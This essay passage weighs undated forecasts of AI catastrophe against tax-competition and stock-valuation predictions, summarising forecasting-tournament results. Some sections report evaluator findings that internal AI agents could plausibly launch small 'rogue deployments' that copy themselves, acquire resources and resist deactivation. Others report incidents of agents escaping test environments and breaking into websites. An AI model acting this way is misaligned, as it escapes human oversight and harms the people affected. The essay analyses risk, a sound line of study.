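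Governments also changed the incentives. In October 2021 more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for multinational companies with annual revenues of at least €750 million. If such a company pays less than 15% in one country, another country can collect the difference. A government that keeps its rate lower no longer attracts much investment and loses the revenue to other countries. The agreement therefore works even if some countries would rather not cooperate, as long as enough others apply it. The European Union, Britain, Japan and others began applying it in 2024.

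The United States, the world's largest economy, did not join them. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there, and a year later the participating countries agreed to exempt American-based multinationals from its main international rules. These companies still have to pay the domestic minimum taxes of countries where they operate, so the minimum still applies to them in part.

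Corporate tax rates fell, as predicted, but so far they haven't reached zero. Anyone who believed in 1985 that competition would lower rates should have been confident of a large fall by 2020, but less confident that rates would reach zero. Similarly, evidence that rivals make AI developers less careful supports the claim that safety will be lower than it would otherwise be, but not the claim that it will keep falling until something terrible happens. That claim also requires that no opposing force grows as safety declines.

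Accidents could be such a force, since OpenAI paused after one. But governments had decades to watch tax rates fall, and could raise a rate that was too low. The OECD first published a report on harmful tax competition in 1998, and the minimum tax took effect 26 years later. If AI development keeps accelerating, developers and governments will have far less time to agree on a minimum standard.

It also matters how low is too low. A country that taxes profits at 21% instead of 28% has less money for schools but can still run them. With AI, there may be a level of precaution below which a powerful system escapes human control, and nobody knows whether competition would push precautions below it. Someone who expects the race to stop short of the bottom still has to explain why it would stop above that level.

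## Do forecasters disagree about whether or about when?

Someone who thinks AI will never cause a catastrophe and someone who expects it to cause one in the year 2500 will both give a very low probability to a catastrophe by 2100. A forecast for a fixed date therefore can't show by itself whether a sceptic rejects the argument or only expects a long wait.

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find out what such sceptics believe. In 2022 it held a tournament on threats to humanity for 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's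 forecasts.

Some readers thought the participants had spent too little time on AI or had heard from the wrong experts. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

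They recruited eleven sceptics, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. For eight weeks the two groups read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

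The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate contributed little even to that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously. By the end, each side could state the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main cause of their disagreement.

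### How much of the gap is about timing?

The groups' forecasts were much closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of harms over a thousand years. The harms were extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, from either misuse of AI or AI itself going wrong.

| When one of these harms happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
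|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers need not add up.)

The concerned group treats AI mainly as a transition risk, which humanity will either survive this century or not. The sceptics treat it more like a lasting danger. If the world reached 2100 without any of these harms, the sceptics would be the more worried group. Going by the medians, they would put the chance of a later disaster at 24% to 35%, while the concerned group would put it at only about 6% to 8%. Decades without these harms should therefore lower the concerned group's credence a great deal and the sceptics' very little.

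Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. They disagreed about whether and when AI will displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". The sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that societies might choose not to use powerful AI widely.

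The 0.12% and 20% figures are for a much narrower outcome than the 30% and 40% figures, so we can't conclude from them that the groups agree about whether disaster will come and differ only about when. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's probability is about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of harms, it is less than five times as high by 2100 and 1.3 times as high over the thousand years. Most of the fall in this ratio therefore comes from widening the outcome rather than extending the date. In percentage points, however, the gap grows from 20 to 27 with the wider set of harms and shrinks to 10 only with the longer period.

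The similar totals are also made up of different risks. The concerned group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in a way that made life much worse, while the concerned group gave 2%. So timing seems to explain much of the disagreement about serious harm in general, but the groups still disagree greatly about whether AI would try to kill everyone. A better test would compare forecasts of extinction alone, century by century.

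Even the narrow question may not cover what many people fear. In the online discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader estimated that the question's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from an AI takeover. It would exclude, for example, a future in which AIs seize power, run a booming economy and leave some people alive. The question about displacement is too broad, because it would include a future in which people happily leave decisions to AI advisers that serve them well. The researchers accepted both points and said they had struggled to find a better definition of a takeover.

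One concerned participant offered an explanation for the rest of the gap. Sceptics list the things that must all go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If each list has five items and everyone, knowing little, gives each item 50%, the sceptic gets about a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned person gets about a 3% chance of survival. Both have multiplied correctly, but they disagree about which outcome needs a special explanation, and five more years of news about AI may not settle that.

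### What is a crux worth?

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues compared the best of them by calculating each one's "value of information", which is how much a forecaster should expect to learn about the main question from its answer.

Let *p* be someone's present probability of catastrophe and *c* their probability that the crux happens. Let *q* be their probability of catastrophe if it does happen, and *r* if it doesn't. Then

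value of information = *c* × *D*(*q*, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × *D*(*r*, *p*),

where

*D*(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

A common way to score a forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. *D* is the improvement in this score that someone should expect from forecasting *q* instead of *p*, if *q* is right. Using logarithms makes a move from 0.1% to 0.2% count for more than it would on an ordinary scale, which matters because the sceptics' probabilities were so low.

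In the study's own example, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, their probability of catastrophe falls to 6.2%, and if not, it rises to 29.7%. The first change has a *D* of 0.123 and the second a *D* of 0.0057, so the value of information is

0.2 × 0.123 + 0.8 × 0.0057 ≈ 0.029.

Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.562 to this person on the same scale, so the crux is worth about 5% of a perfect answer. The share is small because there is only a one in five chance of the news that could cut their probability of catastrophe by three-quarters. The rest of the time, their probability rises by less than five points.

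For the median concerned participant, the best question in the study was about as good as this one. For the median sceptic, the best question was nearly 10% as valuable as an oracle. In each group, the most valuable question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For concerned participants, it was whether leading alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, and for sceptics, it was whether superforecasters would raise theirs to 5%.

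Six questions had no informational value for the median person in either group. One asked whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields showing instrumental convergence. One participant said this would not be very difficult to demonstrate, and another said everything depended on who was judging. These were ten-minute forecasts, so they may not be the participants' settled views, but they suggest that more experiments like the shutdown tests would persuade few people unless both sides agreed beforehand on what would count as evidence.

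### The best shared crux

Because a question can be valuable to each side without bringing their views closer, Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much the answer to each question would be expected to narrow the gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar group of evaluators would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

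In the median pair, the sceptic began at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found these abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic barely more. If evaluators didn't find them, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The pair's combined probability that evaluators would find them was 22%, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points. On the study's logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by about 5%.

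Even this small gain depends on whose probabilities one uses. The concerned participant gave the finding a 31.5% chance, which leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points, because people can't expect evidence to move their own credence in a direction they can predict. Using the sceptic's 15%, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The question narrows the gap on average only because the two disagree about how likely the finding is.

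Among all the participants, the median sceptic gave the finding a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If the finding were made, the median sceptic would raise their probability of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, while the concerned group's median would stay at 25%. Some concerned participants would take the finding as a sign that dangerous AI was coming sooner, but others would be relieved that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

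### Has it happened yet?

By late 2026 evaluators had come close to this finding but had not clearly reached it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models. METR looked for the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against attempts to stop them.

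Robustness is close to the third and vaguest part of the crux, avoiding deactivation. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether an AI would only need to keep spare copies that could restart each other, or would have to break into secure computing centres, which would be much harder. If spare copies are enough, the condition may be nearly met. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

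The report has limits as evidence in either direction. Companies could leave the exercise unannounced and remove private information. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions.

Events outside the laboratory suggest the same thing. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue," But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents escaped their test environments and did things nobody had authorised, including breaking into websites. But escaping a test environment is easier for an agent than staying active while people try to shut it down.

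The second-best shared crux was whether the computing power needed for a leading result would fall a hundredfold within a month. Both groups would take such a drop as a sign that AI was improving itself. METR has found nothing close to that, but it wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

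If evaluators reach the full finding by 2030, the concerned group's forecast of 25% and the sceptics' forecast of 1% will give a likelihood ratio of 25 in favour of the concerned group. If they don't, the ratio will be 99/75, or about 1.3, in favour of the sceptics. As with the Olympiad forecasts by Christiano and Yudkowsky, the result would mostly test people's views of what AI can do, and would be much weaker evidence about what AI would want.

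There seems to be no published follow-up in which the 22 participants say whether the events of 2026 changed their minds. Their predictions about what would change their minds may be a poor guide. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, yet several lowered their forecasts during the project because policymakers were paying attention. Concerned participants were also asked for a quick forecast of the risk of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, and their median was 37%. When they spent about an hour on almost the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their starting point.

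### Does a good record show whom to trust?

If one side had been much better at predicting recent events, that might be a reason to trust it about 2100. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

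| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. General improvements in language models contributed to all four, so the true figure is much lower, but the specialists were still clearly less surprised.

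The specialists did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, and the specialists were further off. One explanation is that specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, which was correct for AI but not for climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue.

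The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about risks by 2100. This doesn't show that the two sides' long-term forecasts are equally good, because 38 questions, many of them about energy or weapons, may be a poor test of judgement about AI. Either way, the sceptics can't use their general forecasting record to dismiss the concerned group, and the concerned group's better guesses about AI benchmarks don't support a 20% risk of catastrophe.

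In the tournament, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others would be. Karger and colleagues suggest that people more freely seek evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. The difference between near and distant forecasts is weak evidence for this, because someone who expects AI to be dangerous only once it passes a threshold should also make ordinary forecasts for the years before then. The overestimate of other people's worry is better evidence, because nothing in the argument about AI implies it.

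In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one superforecaster who had not taken part in the collaboration concluded from the sceptics' refusal to move that a long, informal argument is probably weaker than its supporters think if it fails to persuade careful people after many hours. Others objected that the institute had chosen these people for their scepticism. This is a fair objection to the 2023 study, but the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were not chosen that way, and discussion did not move them much either. Their resistance is a reason to doubt that the argument justifies near certainty. It is a much weaker reason to accept 0.12%, because superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions about world politics that had answers within a year or two. Several sceptics did not find their own numbers comforting, and one wrote that "for us a 1%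 risk is a high risk".

On the tournament's short-term questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but the tournament doesn't show how best to combine the two sides' forecasts for an event like this. The ordinary average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. The geometric mean of the odds, which the study used to combine the pair's forecasts of METR's finding, gives 1.7%. Both answers depend on the institute having invited equal numbers of people from near the two ends of the debate.

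## How does the claim that high share prices will fall back compare?

Investors have watched share prices rise and fall for more than a century, and many predict that when prices are very high compared with companies' profits, they will return to normal at some unstated time. This is also a structural argument, based on the lasting fact that a share is a claim on a company's profits.

Share prices are usually judged by the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides them by companies' average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. A single year's earnings can be misleading. American profits nearly vanished in the financial crisis, so the ordinary price-earnings ratio was above 130 in mid-2009, although shares had recently been at their cheapest for years. *Multiples for Valuation* (Estrada, 2026) gives an average CAPE of 17.6 for American shares between 1871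 and 2025. *Shiller CAPE Ratio* (Leger, 2026) reports that it recently reached 40.3, the highest since late 1999.

### Three things that can follow a high ratio

After CAPE reaches 40.3, prices can fall, earnings can rise, or the ratio can stay high because its normal level has changed. If prices alone bring the ratio back to 17.6, they have to fall by 56%. If prices only keep up with inflation while average earnings grow 2% a year faster than inflation, the ratio returns to 17.6 after about 42 years. If investors have permanently become willing to pay more for a dollar of profit, it may never return.

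"CAPE will come down" is a much safer prediction than "the market will crash", because only a sudden fall in prices is a crash. But investors can do badly without a crash. In *What rate of return can we expect over the next decade?*, Rangvid (2017) splits the return on shares into the dividend yield, the growth of earnings (or of another quantity that prices follow), and the change in the ratio of prices to that quantity. If dividends pay 2% a year and earnings grow by 2%, shareholders earn 4% if the ratio stays the same and nothing if it shrinks by 4% a year.

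### Campbell and Shiller's forecast

In December 1996 the economists John Campbell and Robert Shiller told the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that share prices were worryingly high. They published their analysis in 1998 as *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*. Using American data going back to 1872, they compared the ratio at the start of each year with what happened to share prices over the next ten years. They then fitted a straight line:

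growth in real share prices over ten years = *a* + *b* × log(CAPE) + error.

"Real" means after inflation. Because *b* was negative, higher ratios tended to come before weaker growth. Campbell and Shiller also found that when valuation ratios had returned to their averages in the past, it was mostly because prices had changed, rather than earnings or dividends.

CAPE explained only a few per cent of the variation in returns over one year, but roughly a third of the variation in price growth over ten years. Using a longer record, Estrada finds a correlation of 0.51 between the inverse of CAPE and real returns over the next ten years, which means that CAPE explains a similar share of their variation, about 26%.

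A signal can be much stronger over a decade because its effects add up while luck partly cancels out. Suppose differences in valuation typically change a year's expected return by 3 percentage points, and luck changes the result by 18. Valuation then explains this share of the variation in one-year returns:

3² / (3² + 18²) = 2.7%.

If the ratio stays about as high for ten years, its effect grows to 30 points. Luck grows only to 18 × √10, or about 57 points, because good and bad years offset each other. Valuation now explains

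30² / (30² + 57²) = 22%.

Even a signal that explains a third of the variation reduces the typical forecasting error by only 18%, because √(1 − 1/3) is about 0.82.

In January 1997 CAPE was about 28, and Campbell and Shiller's method implied that share prices would fall by 40% in real terms over the next ten years. By January 2007 they had risen by about 45%. *Semi Rational Exuberance*, a Project Syndicate commentary from near the end of that period, notes that Shiller had expected investors to earn a real return of about zero even with dividends, but they nearly doubled their money. It attributes this about equally to three changes that few people could have foreseen in 1996: faster productivity growth from new technology, a larger share of national income going to profits, and a greater willingness among investors to take risks.

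Campbell and Shiller's forecast would have looked excellent if it had started two years later. The journalist Floyd Norris, quoted in *Alan Greenspan, Market Timer?* (2009), calculated that investors lost 5.1% a year in real terms, or about 41% in total, in the decade to January 2009, even with dividends. But Campbell and Shiller had specified a ten-year period, so their central forecast was wrong. Saying that only the timing was off would discard the time limit that made the forecast testable.

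### Greenspan's warning

Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve's chairman, gave the most famous warning about share prices two days after hearing from Campbell and Shiller. In *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1996), a speech mostly about the central bank's history, he asked how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values". He added that prices could then fall unexpectedly and for a long time, as they had in Japan. The next day the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell by 0.64%.

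The index stood at 744 when Greenspan spoke and had more than doubled by March 2000. It fell to a low of 777 in 2002 and reached its next peak, 1,565, exactly five years later (AdvisorAnalyst, 2012). In March 2009 it fell to 677, its lowest level in 12 years according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stocks' bull market, two years later* (2011). The table shows roughly what $100 would have become if invested on the day of the speech, either in shares with dividends reinvested or in Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government.

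| Date | S&P 500 | $100 in shares | $100 in Treasury bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 5, 1996 | 744 | $100 | $100 |
| March 24, 2000 | 1,527 | $216 | $117 |
| October 9, 2002 | 777 | $114 | $129 |
| October 9, 2007 | 1,565 | $250 | $148 |
| March 9, 2009 | 677 | $112 | $152 |

If Greenspan meant that prices were too high to last, events supported him twice. At both lows, anyone who had moved from shares to Treasury bills after the speech had more money than someone who had kept the shares. The $112 a shareholder had in 2009 bought less than $100 had in 1996, because consumer prices had risen by about a third.

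As advice about when to sell, the warning was poor. Someone who sold in response missed a doubling of share prices before the first fall and was far behind again in 2007. They gained only if they bought back near one of the lows. The perfect time for the warning could be known only years later. R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan's 'irrational exuberance,' then and now* calculates that, judged by the technology-heavy NASDAQ index, it would have been the end of November 1998.

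The verdict also depends on the end date. Elfenbein (2014), in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*, found that a broad index of American shares had returned 8.11% a year since the December 1996 speech, including dividends. On November 3, 2026, the S&P 500 was above 7,500 (Financial News, *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?*, 2026), ten times its level at the time of the speech. Someone who sold in December 1996 and never bought back in made an expensive mistake, even though prices did fall back as they expected.

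Greenspan could hardly be wrong, because he had asked a question and given no price level or date. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, had advised him not to comment on share prices, because people would realise that Greenspan knew no more than anyone else.

### How good is the evidence?

The record of share prices is long, but it contains few separate decades. Campbell and Shiller had only about eleven when they made their forecast, because CAPE can't be calculated until there are ten years of earnings. Researchers often get more data points by starting a new ten-year period every year or every quarter, and Estrada gets 577 from the whole record this way. But the decades that began in 1950 and 1951 share nine years, so they are almost the same observation. Jacob Boudoukh, Ronen Israel and Matthew Richardson, whose abstract appears in Quantpedia's *Problems with a Long Horizon Predictability*,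 conclude that overlapping periods add little information and that the usual statistical corrections still leave the results looking too certain.

Estrada also tried periods that do not overlap and again found a correlation of 0.51. But with only 13 or 14 separate decades, a correlation at least that far from zero would appear by chance about 7% of the time. This is decent evidence that valuations matter, though weaker than you would expect from 577 data points.

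The stronger results over longer periods are also less reassuring than they seem. In *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005) asked what researchers would find if returns were unpredictable. Because CAPE and similar ratios change slowly, high ratios that come before some bad years by luck will also seem to predict the longer periods that contain those years. The share of the variation in returns that the ratios appear to explain then rises roughly in proportion to the length of the period, so 3% at one year could become 30% at ten. The version published in 2008 reports a calculation that, even without any real predictability, the estimated effects over one year and over five would have a correlation of 94%.

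A real effect would also look stronger over ten years than over one, as the earlier example showed. The increase therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and people who cite it as separate confirmation are counting the same evidence twice.

A harder test is to forecast returns using only information that investors had at the time. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal and Welch (2004) ran this test on many proposed signals of the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe investments. The signals included valuation ratios. None would have helped an investor do better than assuming that the premium would equal its past average. The 2008 version of the study found that most of the models had predicted poorly for 30 years.

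Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, repeated the exercise with data through 2021 and 29 newer signals. More than a third of the new signals no longer worked even in the data used to fit them, and half of the rest did poorly in real-time forecasts. A few still performed reasonably well. Estrada gets better results from CAPE when he forecasts ten years ahead using only data from before each forecast. His forecasts have a correlation of 0.56 with actual returns, though forecasts can correlate highly with returns even if they are all much too low.

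Estrada argues that CAPE is most useful when it is unusually high or low. In the top and bottom quarters of its history, he finds a correlation of 0.66 with later real returns, compared with 0.09 in the middle half. Some of this difference is arithmetic, because leaving out the middle values tends to strengthen a correlation, just as height and shoe size would correlate more closely if only the tallest and shortest people were measured.

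### Has the average changed?

The most serious problem with predicting a return to the average is that the average may have changed. In January 2018, Advisor Perspectives' *CAPE Fear* warned that American shares were expensive at a CAPE of 32, whether the normal level was 16, 20 or slightly higher. It argued that most of the reasons given for a higher normal level were temporary. The ratio has risen further since then, and Leger gives its average over the past ten years as 32.6. If that is the new normal, a return to it from 40.3 requires a fall of 19%, not 56%.

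There are reasonable arguments for some increase. Investors can now own hundreds of companies cheaply through a fund, so shares are less risky to hold than in 1900. *The Shiller CAPE Ratio* argues that changes in accounting rules have depressed reported earnings, making CAPE look higher than it would on a consistent measure. But people also said in 1929 and 1999 that the old standards no longer applied.

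Since the early 1990s, CAPE has been below its old average of 17.6 for less than a year, during the financial crisis. Suppose that in late 2009 someone gave 80% credence to the old average still holding and 20% to the normal level having risen. They might think the probability of seventeen years without another return to 17.6 was 15% if the old average held and 60% if the normal level had risen. The likelihood ratio is then one quarter, so after seventeen years without a return, their credence in the old average should fall from 80% to 50%.

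Recent forecasts based on valuation have also been much too low. In March 2017 Rangvid expected American shares to return about 3% a year in real terms over the next decade, roughly half the historical average. By November 2026 the index had more than tripled. Even after inflation and without counting dividends, it had gained more than 8% a year.

Prices still cannot outgrow earnings forever, because investors will not pay an unlimited price for a limited stream of profits. Goyal and Welch concluded in 2004 that any belief that the market was too high had to rest on theory, not on the signals they had tested. The theory gives a good reason to expect a limit, but no way to work out where it is.

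### The chance of a crash after a steep rise

*Bubbles for Fama* (2019), by Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You, examines how the chance of a crash changes after prices have risen very quickly, without trying to say what prices should be. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can reliably recognise a bubble before it bursts.

Greenwood, Shleifer and You looked at American industries from 1926 onwards and found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of the 40 cases the shares then crashed, which they defined as falling by at least 40% within the next two years.

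The chance of a crash depended strongly on how steep the rise had been.

| Gain over the market in the past two years | Approximate chance of a crash in the next two |
|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 20% |
| 100 percentage points | 53% |
| 150 percentage points | 80% |

Selling each industry's shares after their price doubled would not necessarily have been profitable, because many industries that didn't crash kept rising. Later returns were not unusually low on average. Even the industries that crashed usually rose for several more months first, by roughly 30%.

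This is a good model for an undated prediction. Greenwood, Shleifer and You replaced the date with a condition and a time limit, and they counted the cases in which no crash followed. A critic can check whether about half of the next forty such industries crash. Their result also shows that a warning can be informative and still be a poor guide to when to act. A 53% chance of a crash within two years is very high, but an investor still has to guess when in those two years it might come.

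### Why informed investors may not correct prices

If experts know that prices are too high, one might expect them to sell until prices fall. Pessimists can even sell shares they don't own through short selling: they borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back for less and return them.

Suppose a fund had $100 on the day of Greenspan's speech and sold $100 of shares short. If it earned the Treasury-bill rate on the resulting $200 in cash, it would have had $234 by March 2000. But it would have needed $216 to buy back the shares and pay the dividends owed on them, leaving it with only $18. If it had held on until October 2002, it would have had $144, more than if it had simply kept its $100 in Treasury bills. But its lenders and clients would almost certainly have forced it to stop long before then.

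Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained this problem in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997). Most professional investors manage other people's money, and their clients judge them by results. If a manager bets against an overpriced share and its price rises further, the bet becomes more attractive, but the clients see only a loss. They withdraw their money, and the manager has to close the bet at the worst time. This happened to Tiger Management, a large hedge fund that had avoided expensive technology shares. Its clients withdrew billions of dollars, and in March 2000, less than three weeks after the NASDAQ peaked, it announced that it was closing.

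In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier described another reason, which applies even to investors who manage their own money. In their model, traders discover one after another that a share is overpriced, but none knows how many others already know. The price falls only when enough of them sell at about the same time, and anyone who sells too early misses further gains. Each trader therefore has a reason to keep the share for a while after learning that it is overpriced. The crash comes when enough of them have waited as long as they are willing to risk, or when news, perhaps unimportant, leads them to sell together.

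The model shows how a fall can be certain even though its date is unpredictable. That date depends on what each trader expects the others to do, so better information about companies' profits would not reveal the date.

### AI shares in late 2026

AI is now central to the argument about share prices. Leger doesn't think a CAPE of 40.3 means a crash is near, because valuations have been poor predictors of returns over one to five years. But he uses the ratio to estimate returns of only 1.3% a year, before inflation, over the next 16 years. At that rate, an investor would gain about 23% in total and would probably lose purchasing power, even without a disastrous year.

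Optimists can answer that CAPE makes companies with fast-growing profits look too expensive, because it compares today's price with average earnings over the past ten years. If a company's real earnings have grown by 20% a year for a decade, its latest earnings are about twice its ten-year average, so a CAPE of 40 is equivalent to an ordinary price-earnings ratio of about 20. With growth of 2% a year, it is equivalent to about 37. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether the recent profit growth will last, which CAPE doesn't measure.

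Central bankers are more worried about how companies are paying for the AI boom. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The bank warned that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread to others, though Britain's financial system had coped well so far. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the bank's estimate that the largest cloud-computing companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as last year.

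The debt could turn a disappointment into a crash, because a borrower who misses a payment may have to sell at once, while shareholders who own their shares outright can wait for profits. EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) reports that Andrew Bailey, the bank's governor, said that AI investment poses a risk if markets overvalue the returns, if profits arrive late or if public trust weakens. AI could therefore succeed as a technology while many of its investors lose money. Most people who bought internet shares in 1999 lost money, even though the internet changed the economy as people then expected.

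Bailey and his colleagues have not said that prices will certainly fall, or when. Their warning is easier to check than Greenspan's in one respect, because they have described how trouble would spread. If AI companies' shares fell sharply and lenders in other markets were unaffected, that would count against their warning.

### How far the comparison goes

Someone who predicts that high share prices will fall can point to a measured average, about 150 years of data and several earlier peaks. Someone who predicts that AI will permanently disempower humanity has no such average and no earlier cases to count. They can study weaker AI systems, but that is like estimating the chance of a market crash from how people trade with pocket money.

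The record of share price forecasts should make people on both sides of the AI debate more modest. Even with all this data, economists still disagree about the normal level of CAPE, and some of their best-supported forecasts have been far wrong for a decade or more. It would be surprising if anyone could do better by reasoning about a technology that does not yet exist. This counts equally against credences of 99% and 0.01% in catastrophe.

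The comparison partly supports those who worry about AI. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model shows that an argument can be sound without giving a date. AI developers under competitive pressure resemble the model's traders, who lose by being the first to sell. If that resemblance holds, the fact that well-informed companies keep building AI is only weak evidence that they think it is safe.

But there is a limit to how far share prices can rise above earnings. The further they rise, the larger the fall needed to return to any given average, and the harder it becomes to find buyers who will pay even more. Nothing similar guarantees that the danger from AI grows with each year that passes without a failure.

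Belief in the prediction also has opposite effects in the two cases. As the R Street Institute's article points out, a fall in prices has to surprise most people, because otherwise they would already have sold. A warning about share prices would therefore come true almost immediately if everyone believed it, whereas if everyone believed a warning about AI, they might prevent the disaster and the warning would then seem to have been wrong.

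The largest difference is whether people can recover from acting at the wrong time. An investor who sold in December 1996 had missed a gain of about $99 on every $100 by March 2000, but could buy shares again on any trading day. Investors who sold too late in 2000 could recover if they waited long enough. Nobody could recover from acting too late to prevent human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

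This changes how confident someone needs to be before taking precautions. Suppose a country would give up fifty years of its income to avoid a catastrophe, and a precaution costs 1% of its income this year. The precaution is worth its cost if it lowers this year's chance of catastrophe by more than

1% / 50 = 0.02 percentage points.

If the government has only 10% credence in the argument for catastrophe, the precaution needs to lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points if the argument is right. So the government could reasonably pay for it while thinking the argument is probably wrong. But this calculation doesn't make the argument more likely to be right. Someone who defends a credence of 90% by pointing to the size of the loss is confusing whether the argument is right with whether the precaution is worth paying for.

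Taking a precaution too early can also do permanent harm. If a pause delays a medicine by five years, people it could have saved will die in the meantime, and a careful developer may never regain its lead over a careless one. These losses, and the chance that the precaution won't work, should be weighed against its expected benefits.

An investor who has sold can at least decide in advance to buy again when CAPE falls to, say, 20, though that may take decades. A government that restricts AI because of an undated warning has no such number. Unless it says beforehand what evidence would let it relax the restriction, it could keep the restriction, and its drawbacks, indefinitely, because each year without a failure would seem to justify continuing.

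## Why did some undated predictions come true and others fail?

People who issue undated warnings like to cite earlier warnings that came true. Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example is Szilard, who was right about nuclear weapons. Their critics can cite the many people who wrongly expected the world to run out of food. Neither example proves much, because people remember spectacular successes and failures and forget the rest.

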